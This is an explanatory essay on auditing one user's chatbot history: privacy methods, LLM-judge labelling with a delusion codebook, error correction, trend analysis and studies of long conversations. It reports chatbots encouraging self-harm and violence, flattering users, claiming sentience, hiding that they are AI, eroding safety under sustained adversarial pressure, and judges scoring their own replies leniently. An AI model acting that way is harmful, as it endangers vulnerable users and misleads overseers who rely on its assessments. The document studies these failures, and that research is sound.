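Clio's privacy depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, define it as follows. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

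Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a count, the usual method is to add random noise in proportion to how much one record could change the count.

Suppose a company wants to publish how often its users asked for reassurance about their health last month. Its 10,000 users asked 50,000 times, and the company counts at most 30 requests from each. To hide everything any one user did, it treats a user's whole month as one record. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 30/ε = 30. The published total might be 50,021 instead of 50,000, an error too small to matter.

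Suppose the company adds the same noise to the man's own count. The true count is 30, but the published one could easily be 4 or 71. A cleverer method wouldn't solve this, because the privacy guarantee limits how much any result can reveal about whether he asked thirty times or never, which is the difference the audit is meant to detect. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

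The privacy guarantee therefore depends on what counts as a record. Urania, the system Liu and colleagues built at Google, produces Clio-style topic summaries with differential privacy and treats each conversation as a record. It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, drops clusters whose noisy size is too small, and picks up to five keywords from each conversation it samples. It then adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes each summary, so the model has no private text to repeat.

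Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe ε as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions". In Urania, this holds only for users with one conversation. With δ = 0, the limit for a user with thirty conversations is e^(30ε), or about ten trillion when ε = 1, which gives no protection in practice. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the user with the longest history, whom an auditor would most want to study.

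Knop and Liu also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio without the noise. They conclude that Urania protects privacy significantly better, but the test is weak because the attack hardly worked even without the noise. The noise also removed some detail, as stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less precise clusters. Even so, model judges often preferred Urania's summaries, in one comparison up to 70% of the time.

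### Analysis in secure hardware

In Urania, the company's computers still handle the original conversations. Google dealt with this in another system by using trusted execution environments, processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and can prove to outsiders which program is running. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses this system to analyse transcripts from Recorder, the voice-recording app on its Pixel phones.

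When users agree to help improve the app, their phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. A key service, itself running in secure hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs that the phone has approved. One of these programs uses Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, to assign each transcript to a topic. Google receives only the totals, after the system has added noise with ε = 1. Outsiders can check whether the published code matches what the hardware reports it is running.

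Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware might still leak information through the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs and their patterns of memory access. They also explain that the privacy guarantee covers a single upload, so it covers a user's whole week only if the phone uploads once a week. Lagzdin and Ramage nevertheless call the guarantee "user-level". By the rule Knop and Liu give for combining results, a year of weekly analyses at ε = 1 could add up to ε = 52 for one person.

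Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that user. This suits a system for studying a population, but it rules out an audit of one person. Google's 2026 work also focuses on populations. Tandon (2026), in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, presented the same combination of secure hardware, a labelling model and noise. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes insights about a population that don't reveal any individual's content.

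But secure hardware can be used without noise. The hardware hides the text from the company that runs the computers, and the noise is there to hide individuals from whoever reads the results. If the man is the only reader, he doesn't need it. He could send his encrypted history to a large model in secure hardware and get back his exact monthly counts, which would avoid the weakness of small models on laptops. Part of the infrastructure for this exists. Google says that Private AI Compute, its cloud system for running AI on users' data, decrypts that data only inside a protected environment that its administrators can't enter. The published descriptions of these systems don't include a history audit.

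Noisy totals could then show how the man's use compares with other people's, which his own history can't. To learn whether thirty requests a month is unusual, he needs to know how many users make none, one to five, six to twenty, and so on. If the system first counted each person's requests and then placed that person in one of these groups, it would need very little noise, because each user would add just one to a single group's total. The totals for the heaviest users would be the least precise, since those groups contain the fewest people.

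That calculation requires the system to keep each person's conversations together until it has counted them. Google's system treats every upload separately, but Cheu and colleagues plan to let it regroup uploads by person and period, such as one person's uploads from one week. This would happen inside the secure hardware, using an identifier that Google can't see. A history audit would need the identifier to last for months, but they also plan to let phones change it periodically.

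## Labelling every message: codebooks and model judges

Counting the man's worried questions each month requires a label for every message, whether the model that assigns the labels runs on his laptop or on a company's servers. In a Stanford-led study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues labelled 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The team published its codebook, the model judge's prompt and the results of a human check for each behaviour, so readers can see how the team made the labels and which ones are reliable.

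### From raw logs to a codebook

Many of the participants came from a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and others had appeared in news stories. One person's log has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while the smallest has 125. Five people supplied only one conversation. The files for nearly half of the participants don't include the model's name. Among messages where the model is known, 81% involve OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% involve GPT-5.

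The researchers first had to turn each file into a plain sequence of messages. A ChatGPT export stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited an earlier message or asked for a different answer. They kept the branch that the export marks as current and dropped the rest. An audit of reassurance seeking might need to include the other branches, because a user who presses "regenerate" four times until an answer calms him has in effect asked five times.

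They then read logs to draft the codes, taking some inspiration from clinical types of delusion. Of the 28 codes they kept, 18 describe the chatbot's messages and 10 describe the user's. Each codebook entry has a description, a list of what to include and exclude, one example that fits the code and one that doesn't. The code for "grand significance", for instance, covers claims that the user or the user's ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, and excludes ordinary encouragement.

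Much of the text describes exclusions. A love poem from the chatbot to the user counts as romantic interest, but one it drafted for the user to send to someone else does not. Role-play was especially difficult, and the researchers needed many rounds of revision before the judge could distinguish it from participants' real beliefs.

A codebook written for delusions doesn't transfer easily to other harms. None of the 28 codes covers reassurance seeking, and the definition of "positive affirmation", a code in the sycophancy category, includes reassurance without praise. Under that definition, the thirty accurate and kind answers about a fluttering heart could all count as sycophantic. An auditor of the man's chats would have to write and check a new code.

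### How the judge scores a message

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, applies one code at a time. It is instructed to base its decision on the target message and to use the three earlier messages only to clarify the meaning. It must return a score from 0 to 10, a short rationale, and exact quotes that support the decision, so that a person checking the label can see at once which words triggered it.

The researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels using cutoffs they had chosen on a separate set of human-labelled messages. Twelve codes, including all eight that concern suicide, self-harm or violence, have a stricter cutoff of 9 instead of 7. *DelusionEval*, a later paper from the same group, explains that the aim was to maximise precision, the share of flags that are correct. As a result, a veiled reference to suicide with a score of 8 is not flagged.

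### Checking the judge against people

To test the labels, the researchers took 10 messages the judge had marked as positive and 10 random messages for each code, 560 in all. Three people labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer, and their majority vote was the reference. The judge matched it 77.9% of the time. The human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.613, which may be higher than outsiders would reach, because all the raters had helped write the paper and knew the codebook well.

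The overall figures overstate the judge's performance because half of the sample was messages the judge had selected, which made behaviours far more common in the sample than in the logs. On the 280 random messages, the judge's kappa was 0.448, compared with 0.566 overall. The judge flagged 49 of these messages (17.5%), and the human majority agreed with 19, so about three flags in five were wrong. Humans found behaviours in 8.9% of the messages, roughly half the judge's rate.

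The codes also differ enormously, as this selection shows.

| Behaviour | Flags the human majority upheld | Kappa, judge and humans | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 9 of 12 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
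| Chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Each row rests on only 20 messages, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest different fixes. People hardly agreed with each other about grand significance or friendship, which suggests that the definitions are too vague for anyone to apply. They agreed very well about facilitating violence, so the problem there is the judge. The judge's 100% accuracy on "dismisses counterevidence" means very little, because neither it nor the human majority found any examples in the sample.

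Some of the judge's errors are easy to understand. In one message, a chatbot begged a distressed user to put a knife down. The judge labelled this as discouraging violence toward others, although the user seemed to be the one in danger. In another case, the judge labelled a message as summarizing the user's words, and all three human raters disagreed. The researchers concluded that the judge was perhaps right, so the human majority used as the reference can also be wrong.

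For the two most serious user codes, two researchers read every message the judge had flagged. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the small sample, 8 of 10 flags for violent thoughts had been correct, which made the judge look more accurate than it was. Reading every flagged message removes false alarms but doesn't find messages the judge missed, such as any that referred to suicide only by euphemism.

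In an audit of one person, someone could read every message flagged for a rare behaviour in an afternoon. The researchers recommend their openly available tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages. A web tool described in Is My AI Alive's *How the Analysis Works* goes further, applying all 28 codes to a user's own chat and attaching a finding to individual messages. It bases each finding's confidence level on how well the human raters agreed. The label for facilitating violence would therefore get high confidence, even though the judge usually got it wrong.

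### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

When there are too many flags to read, an auditor can still correct the total. This requires two numbers from a human-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of messages with the behaviour that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of messages without the behaviour that it leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. The judge's flags are then a mixture of hits and false alarms:

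observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of 10,000 messages. The true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. So about 128 messages show the behaviour, and the judge catches 103 of them. The other 197 of its 300 flags, about two thirds, are false. Most flags are false because the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages, and there are almost 9,900 of those.

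The formula gives an accurate rate only if the specificity is accurate. If the specificity in this example were 0.99, the true rate would be 2.5%. If it were 0.97, the true rate would be zero, and every flag would be a false alarm. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 750 messages that don't show the behaviour. The 20 messages per code in Moore and colleagues' check are far too few.

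The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the history as in the sample, which is doubtful if researchers tested it on conversations about machine consciousness and then run it on conversations about chest pain. The correction does not identify which flags are false, and adding up the errors over a person's whole history creates further problems.

A strict cutoff can evidently still produce flags worth reading for a rare behaviour if the behaviour is explicit, though the number of cases it misses is unknown. The study had 12 false flags for suicidal thoughts. If about half of its 391,562 messages came from users, that is fewer than one per 10,000 user messages. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 would have produced almost 4,000 false flags.

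### What the 19 people's chats contained

Moore and colleagues found at least one sycophantic behaviour in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, lower than the 80% sometimes quoted for the study. More than 45% of all messages, including users', showed signs of delusion. These are averages across participants, so each person counts equally, whether they had 125 messages or 121,415.

The human check helps show which of the detailed rates to believe. The judge flagged 21.2% of the chatbots' messages for claiming or implying sentience, and people upheld nearly all such flags in the sample. It flagged 37.5% for grand significance, but people upheld only 4 of the 13 they checked. If the same share of all those flags were correct, the real rate would be closer to 12%, although 13 messages are too few to be sure.

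The preprint gives two figures for how many users expressed romantic interest in their chatbot, 19 in one passage and 15 in another. The lower figure matches the paper's table of codes, which counts only participants with at least five flagged messages, so the higher one probably includes people with as few as one. A quarter of the sampled flags for this code were wrong, so 15 is the safer figure.

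After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. Romantic messages from chatbots made up at least 11.5% of all messages, so by the researchers' method the chance of finding one among any three messages is already about 31%, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise the chance from 31% to about 77%.

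Romantic exchanges cluster in certain people's chats, and a romantic message in the middle of a long role-play will usually have others on both sides of it, so the comparison doesn't show that the user's message caused the reply. Comparing each romantic message with other moments in the same conversation would be more informative.

Messages with romantic interest also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and claims of sentience predicted a smaller increase. The researchers regressed the number of messages remaining on whether the code was present, controlling for the message's relative position in the conversation. But a message halfway through any conversation has half of it left, so controlling for position means the analysis mostly compares the total lengths of conversations. It shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long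 ones. They may keep people talking, or they may eventually come up when people talk for thousands of messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The most alarming results concern users in crisis. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. One passage of the preprint gives the last rate as 17%, but a figure caption in the preprint and the researchers' later summary, which cites the published conference paper, both give 33.3%. The 17% seems to be the discouragement rate, given by mistake.

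Even the 33.3% is uncertain, because people checked the 82 violent messages from users, but the chatbots' replies have only the judge's label. In the sample, people upheld just 3 of 10 flags for facilitating violence, though flags that come straight after a real threat are probably right more often. The behaviour certainly occurred. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and then taking revenge with her beside him. It is much less certain how often chatbots replied this way, and only two participants had five or more messages with violent thoughts. Futurism reported that Jared Moore, the first author, called these conversations "edge cases" within the group.

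### The missing comparison

Everyone in the study had reported harm, so its results can't show which behaviours distinguish harmful use from ordinary use. Positive affirmation appeared in an average of 65% of the chatbot's messages. If GPT-4o praised contented users just as often, an auditor couldn't treat a high rate of praise in someone's history as evidence of harm.

Moore and colleagues do not suggest using the codes to classify a log as delusional, and they note that several of the behaviours also occur in harmless chats. They had no official diagnoses and little information about participants' mental health beyond the logs and what people reported.

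Two companion studies also draw on people who were affected, so they don't fill the gap. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through one. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking to model how a user and a chatbot influence each other over time.

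A better comparison would be to run the same judge over histories from a general panel, such as the four-country panel of ChatGPT donors, and match users by model and period. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only reflect which version of ChatGPT each had used. Some panel members would also have come to harm, so researchers would need to ask about that separately.

### Replaying the conversations with newer models

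Most of the 19 people's chats were with models that OpenAI has since replaced. To test how newer models behave in the same situations, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. In each, the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours from the codebook. A new model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a judge scores. The test then discards that reply and moves on to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's reply back in its place.

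The table shows how often the replies contained four of the behaviours.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
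| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

Every new model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots did, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad replies, so almost any new replies would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and its rate still fell from 85.4% to 36.7% when the researchers reran it. The rerun is therefore the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions much less often than the rerun GPT-4o did, while Grok 4.20 endorsed them more often.

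Selection may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4o's replayed responses and its original ones. The replay leaves out the company's system prompt, the user's stored memory and everything before the 20-message stretch, and it may use a different version of the model. Moore and colleagues conclude that DelusionEval may underestimate how often some deployed chatbots behave this way. The test could also overestimate it, because the new model has to continue a conversation full of another chatbot's mystical talk, a point it might never have reached on its own.

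Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romance, friendship or a unique bond in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically significant difference.

When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before each stretch of conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of the rise may reflect different chats, because the second figure covers only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, and all the stretches for this behaviour came from six people.

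The researchers found a similar pattern in a broader analysis. Each additional 100 messages was associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional content and 4 points less discouragement of harm, even after they adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An auditor who replays only the last few messages of a long chat may therefore get a safer answer than the user did.

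DelusionEval also used a different judge, GPT-5.1. The paper reports a kappa of 0.566 for its scoring, but that figure is for Gemini 3 Flash on all 28 codes. On the 16 codes in the test, kappa was 0.509 for GPT-5.1 and 0.562 for Gemini, according to the appendix, although GPT-5.1 had slightly higher raw accuracy. DelusionEval used a cutoff of 5 for the harm codes, whereas the original study used 9. Rates from the study and the test are therefore not comparable, even for behaviours with the same name.

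A judge can also change while its name stays the same. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots handle delusions, Kirgis (2026) tested the same model endpoint (the address programs use to reach a model) twice in two months and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. If a judge changed like that halfway through labelling a history, the man might seem to start seeking reassurance in the week of the update. An auditor can guard against this by labelling the whole history with one dated version of the judge, and by keeping a set of human-labelled messages to rerun whenever the version changes.

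Researchers who want to test their own judge can apply for access to the DelusionEval conversations. The release has 725 stretches and 18 codes, slightly more than the paper describes. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) forbids using the data to diagnose identifiable people or screen them for jobs or insurance.

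## From labels to a finding about the whole history

Once a judge has labelled the man's chats, the man has a long list of dates, each marked yes or no. He wants to know something simpler, such as whether he asks about his heart more often than he did in the spring. The first obstacle is that false alarms accumulate as the history gets longer.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. The people who gave their histories to Karnam and colleagues had about 460 conversations each on average. A harmless user with that many can expect 460 × 0.005 = 2.3 false flags, and the chance of at least one is:

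1 − 0.995^460 ≈ 0.90

So nine in ten harmless users would have at least one flagged conversation in their history. Even wrongly flagging only 0.5% of harmless conversations is hard for a judge that labels single messages. The median conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied had 14 messages, about seven of them from the user. To stay at 0.5% for conversations of that length, the judge could wrongly flag only one user message in 1,400.

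One remedy is to ignore a history until it has several flags, with a threshold that rises with the length of the history. If the judge's errors are independent of each other, a harmless user with 460 conversations has only about a 0.3% chance of getting eight or more false flags. A harmless user with 2,000 conversations would get ten on average and has a 78% chance of getting at least eight.

The judge's errors are correlated within a user, because people return to the same subjects. For example, the judge may repeatedly mistake a nurse's weekly work questions about chest pain for anxiety. Suppose 5% of harmless users have a recurring topic like this, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of their conversations but only 0.26% of everyone else's. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but nearly everyone with such a topic will reach eight flags, so the rule wrongly picks out about 5% of harmless users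 instead of 0.3%.

That difference determines whether the rule is usable. Suppose ten of 1,000 users have the problem and the rule catches eight of them. It would also flag about three users without the problem if errors were independent, but about 50 if topics recurred.

An auditor can avoid assuming independence by running the same judge over the complete histories of people who came to no harm and counting the flags in each. If one in a hundred of these histories has more than 15 flags, 15 is a defensible threshold for histories of similar length. When auditing one person, it also helps to group the flags by topic and read a few from each group, because the judge may have repeated a single mistake, such as flagging a nurse's work questions eight times.

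### Frequency, timing and sequence

The simplest measure is a monthly rate, either a count or a share. If the man asks for reassurance in 10 of 40 conversations in March and 10 of 200 in June, the count is unchanged but the share has fallen from 25% to 5%. The share may have fallen only because he started using the assistant for programming, and his worry may be no better, so an auditor should report both numbers.

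To find a trend, the auditor compares his recent months with his earlier ones. The first few weeks may be a poor baseline, because people often try out a new assistant on all sorts of things. If he downloads his history because he has just had a terrible month, that month will look bad against almost any baseline. Checking again two months later would show whether the change was temporary.

An auditor can measure the timing of repeated requests by the gaps between them. If a user asks twelve times in a year, the typical gap is 30 days when he asks monthly and about one day when all twelve requests fall in the two weeks after his father's heart attack. The last gap is still open when he downloads the file. If he hasn't asked for three weeks by then, the auditor should record a gap of at least three weeks, since leaving it out would hide a recovery.

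Kirgis found that in simulated 20-turn conversations in the ordinary chat interface from 2025, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred a troubled user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern would probably be better for a user in growing trouble.

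A sequence measure shows how often one behaviour follows another. For behaviours X and Y, the auditor calculates the chance that Y appears in the K messages after X and compares it with the chance that Y appears in any K messages. Moore and colleagues used a measure of this kind, with K = 3, to examine what followed a user's romantic messages.

Their judge read each message together with the three before it. If the user's romantic message was among those three, it may have influenced the label the judge gave a chatbot message. Relabelling a sample of replies with the user's message hidden would show how much the labels depend on it.

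With many codes, some patterns will appear by chance. Moore and colleagues' 28 codes form 756 ordered pairs. If none of the behaviours were related, testing each pair at the conventional 5% significance level would still produce about 38 false links. An auditor should therefore choose the few sequences of interest before looking at the history.

### Separating one person's change from the group's

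Researchers who combine many histories can also mistake a change in who uses the assistant for a change in the users themselves. Suppose Anna asks for verdicts in 20% of her personal questions and uses the assistant only in 2023, while Ben asks for them in 60% of his and uses it only in 2025. The combined rate triples between those years, although neither of them has changed.

The usual solution is a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each person:

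logit P = α_i + βt

Here P is the probability that a message sent by person i at time t shows the behaviour. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The intercept α_i is that person's own level, so a difference between Anna's and Ben's levels does not affect the trend. The slope β is the yearly change in the logit, and e^β is the odds ratio for one year.

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of shares. Cheng and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.40 for oracle-style requests among their donors' personal questions. If someone starts at a 40% share, the odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying by 1.40 gives 0.933, which converts back to a share of 0.933 / 1.933, or about 48%. The share has risen by eight percentage points, or a fifth, rather than by 40%. With the ends of the 95% confidence interval (1.20 to 1.63), the new share would be between 44% and 52%.

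Cheng and colleagues also fitted a version that separates two measures of time. One is how late a message is compared with the sender's other messages, which had an odds ratio of 1.35. The other is how late the sender's messages are on average compared with other people's, which had an odds ratio of 1.52, but that could have been chance (p = 0.08). So people did change, and the trend was not just due to new donors who asked for more verdicts.

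Even so, β is an average over 52 people, and some of them may have changed in the opposite direction. To learn about himself, the man has to fit a slope to his own messages. He would need roughly 400 relevant messages spread evenly over two years to distinguish an odds ratio of 1.40 from no change, or about 1,600 over one year. Messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so he would actually need more. Many users' histories will be too short to show anything but a large change.

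### Other explanations for a trend

**The model changed.** *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* uses donated conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, a period that covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats, and checked the replies for behaviours such as flattery, claiming feelings and offering to replace human company. GPT-4o showed these behaviours in 39.9% of checks, GPT-5.5 in 27.2% and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in 19.2%. Someone who typed the same things throughout would have seen these behaviours fall by about half between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra.

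A newer model can also get worse in one respect while improving overall. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower total than Opus 4.7, but when users seemed to take it for a person, it was 16 percentage points more likely to fail to say that it was an AI.

Knowing a model's name isn't enough to tell how it behaved. In the tests Kirgis compared, a GPT-5 endpoint kept its name but went from about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in August 2025 to roughly the opposite in October. GPT-4o also behaved nearly twice as badly when researchers used the programming interface as in the chat window that ordinary people use.

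Where the export names the model, an auditor can add a term for it:

logit P = α_i + βt + γ_m

The new term γ_m lets the level jump when the user switches to model m, and β then measures the change while the model stays the same. This works badly if each model lasted only a few weeks, and it can't handle an update the company made without changing the model's name. A jump in many users' histories in the same week would be a better sign of a silent update, but detecting it requires access to many histories.

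The unadjusted trend shows how the man's behaviour changed, and adjusting for the model helps to explain why. But if a warmer model led him to ask more often, the adjusted trend leaves out some of the assistant's influence, which the audit is meant to measure. The randomised trial that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed suggests this can happen, since the chatbot's manner affected how often people asked for its judgment.

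**The topics changed.** Suppose a diagnosis raises the man's health conversations from 10% of the total to 50%, and a fifth of them contain a plea for reassurance both before and after the diagnosis. Those pleas go from appearing in 2% of all his conversations to 10%, although he is no more anxious in any given health conversation. Calculating the rate within each topic would show that only the mix of topics changed. But if anxiety makes him start so many health conversations, that calculation would hide the problem.

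The topic of a conversation also affects how the assistant responds. On questions about parenting, the models that Huang and colleagues tested spoke as if they were human, using words such as "we" and "ours", in 92% of the relevant checks. The benchmark has few such questions, so the figure is rough, but a new parent who starts asking about parenting could see the assistant's language change suddenly because of the topic, even if the assistant itself is the same.

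**The person used it more.** Cheng and colleagues' donors roughly doubled their messages each year, and their oracle-style requests grew 2.27-fold. As a share of all messages, those requests showed no clear rise (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.24), partly because donors asked the assistant to write personal messages for them much less often, which the study also counts as oracle use. Oracle requests other than writing requests did rise as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.30). An auditor could therefore report that oracle use in the same 52 histories "more than doubled", "rose" or "stayed flat", depending on what they count and what they divide by.

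### Reading the whole history or reading summaries

An auditor could give a model the entire history and ask it to describe any notable patterns, instead of counting labels. If a turn averages 300 words, a history of 2,750 turns has more than 800,000 words, which is close to the length of the complete works of Shakespeare.

Judges can be consistent on short conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each score complete simulated conversations about mental health, none longer than ten turns. The two models' scores correlated at 0.91, and rewording the instructions made little difference.

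Longer texts may be harder to judge reliably. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Laban and others in which models' performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions for a task arrived over several turns, though judging a finished transcript may be easier than doing a task. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, mention earlier evidence that models pay uneven attention to different parts of a long text. They also warn that a hostile conversation may sway a judge that reads all of it. Such a judge might rate a harmless late reply as harmful because of what came before.

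The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave their own replies lower concern scores than other judges did. A user who pastes a history back into the chatbot that produced it may therefore get an overly favorable assessment.

Summaries make the text manageable but can remove the evidence. "User asked about palpitations and received general advice" accurately summarizes a conversation that began "I know you told me yesterday, but", yet it omits those words, which are the best sign that the user is seeking reassurance. A single summary of the whole history is worse, because "often worries about his heart" could describe five conversations or five hundred.

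A better method is to have the model fill in a short form for each conversation, recording the date, what the user feared, any new symptom and whether the user mentions having asked before. Ordinary software can then count the entries and measure the gaps between them without error. The model is still useful for linking entries that use different words, such as a flutter in May, a "skipped beat" in June and a strange smartwatch reading in July. A person can then read the original conversations behind any pattern.

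None of these studies gave a judge a history of many conversations, so it is unclear how much a judge reading a whole history would miss. A researcher could easily test this by inserting thirty dated requests for reassurance into a long, harmless history, then checking whether each method finds them and how often it reports patterns that nobody inserted.

### Does the whole show more than the parts?

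Auditing a whole history makes sense only if the history contains something its separate replies do not. Some evidence suggests that the separate replies are enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues had one judge score each turn by itself and another score the complete conversation. A conversation's average turn score correlated with its overall score at 0.87, so the two shared about three quarters of their variance. Someone who only wants to find the worst conversations could apparently score the turns separately and average the scores.

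The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the nine chatbots differed so much that almost any two sensible measures would correlate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, and Grok 4 scored worst. Both judges were also Claude models using the same rubric. Clinicians who rated single turns agreed with each other much less (a correlation of 0.41).

An average also doesn't show the order of the scores. Scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have the same average as 8, 6, 4 and 2, but the first conversation is getting worse and the second is recovering. Weilnhammer and colleagues found both patterns in their data, along with conversations that stayed safe and others that became unsafe early and stayed that way.

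*EUDAIMONIA* offers evidence that even the first reply helps predict whether later ones will break the same rule. Huang and colleagues took 270 conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 and had another model play the user for three more exchanges. At least one of the next three replies broke a given rule in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where it had not. An auditor who read only first replies would have a fair idea of which conversations were bad, but would miss problems in nearly half of those that looked fine.

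Flags also cluster within conversations. After a bad opening, each later reply had about a 68% chance of breaking the rule again. If those chances were independent, at least one of three later replies would have broken it in 97% of cases, but the actual figure was 82.4%. So the assistant broke the rule repeatedly in some conversations and not at all after the opening in others. This is another reason for an auditor not to treat ten flags in one conversation as ten separate pieces of evidence.

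Tests of longer conversations suggest the opposite. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google by having a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. An automatic classifier rated 85–100% of the assistants' first replies safe. That share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st.

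In the later part of the conversations, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that an assistant's earlier concessions may make further ones more likely, though a harmless-looking message can still pursue a harmful aim. Weilnhammer and colleagues have more direct evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. After they rewrote one bad reply, the next five scored 0.41 points lower on average, with no clear sign of the effect wearing off.

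These findings are compatible because a first reply can show which conversations are likely to go wrong without showing how far wrong they will go. But every test covers a single conversation, and a simulated user wrote all the new user messages.

| Test | Length | How the assistant's behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 turns | Steady after a bad opening, slowly worse after a clean one |
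| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Up to 10 turns | More concerning on average, with some recoveries |
| Kirgis | 20 turns | Referrals to help fell with ChatGPT-4o and rose with ChatGPT-5 |
| Salmani and Lewis | 51 turns | Far fewer safe replies |

Years of use could be worse or better than these tests suggest. An assistant with memory can carry a bad pattern from one conversation to the next, but a new chat without memory starts fresh, and between conversations people sleep, see friends and visit doctors. Kirgis explicitly leaves memory and repeated sessions untested. Salmani and Lewis's user was trying to get something forbidden, which is very different from a frightened man asking about his heart.

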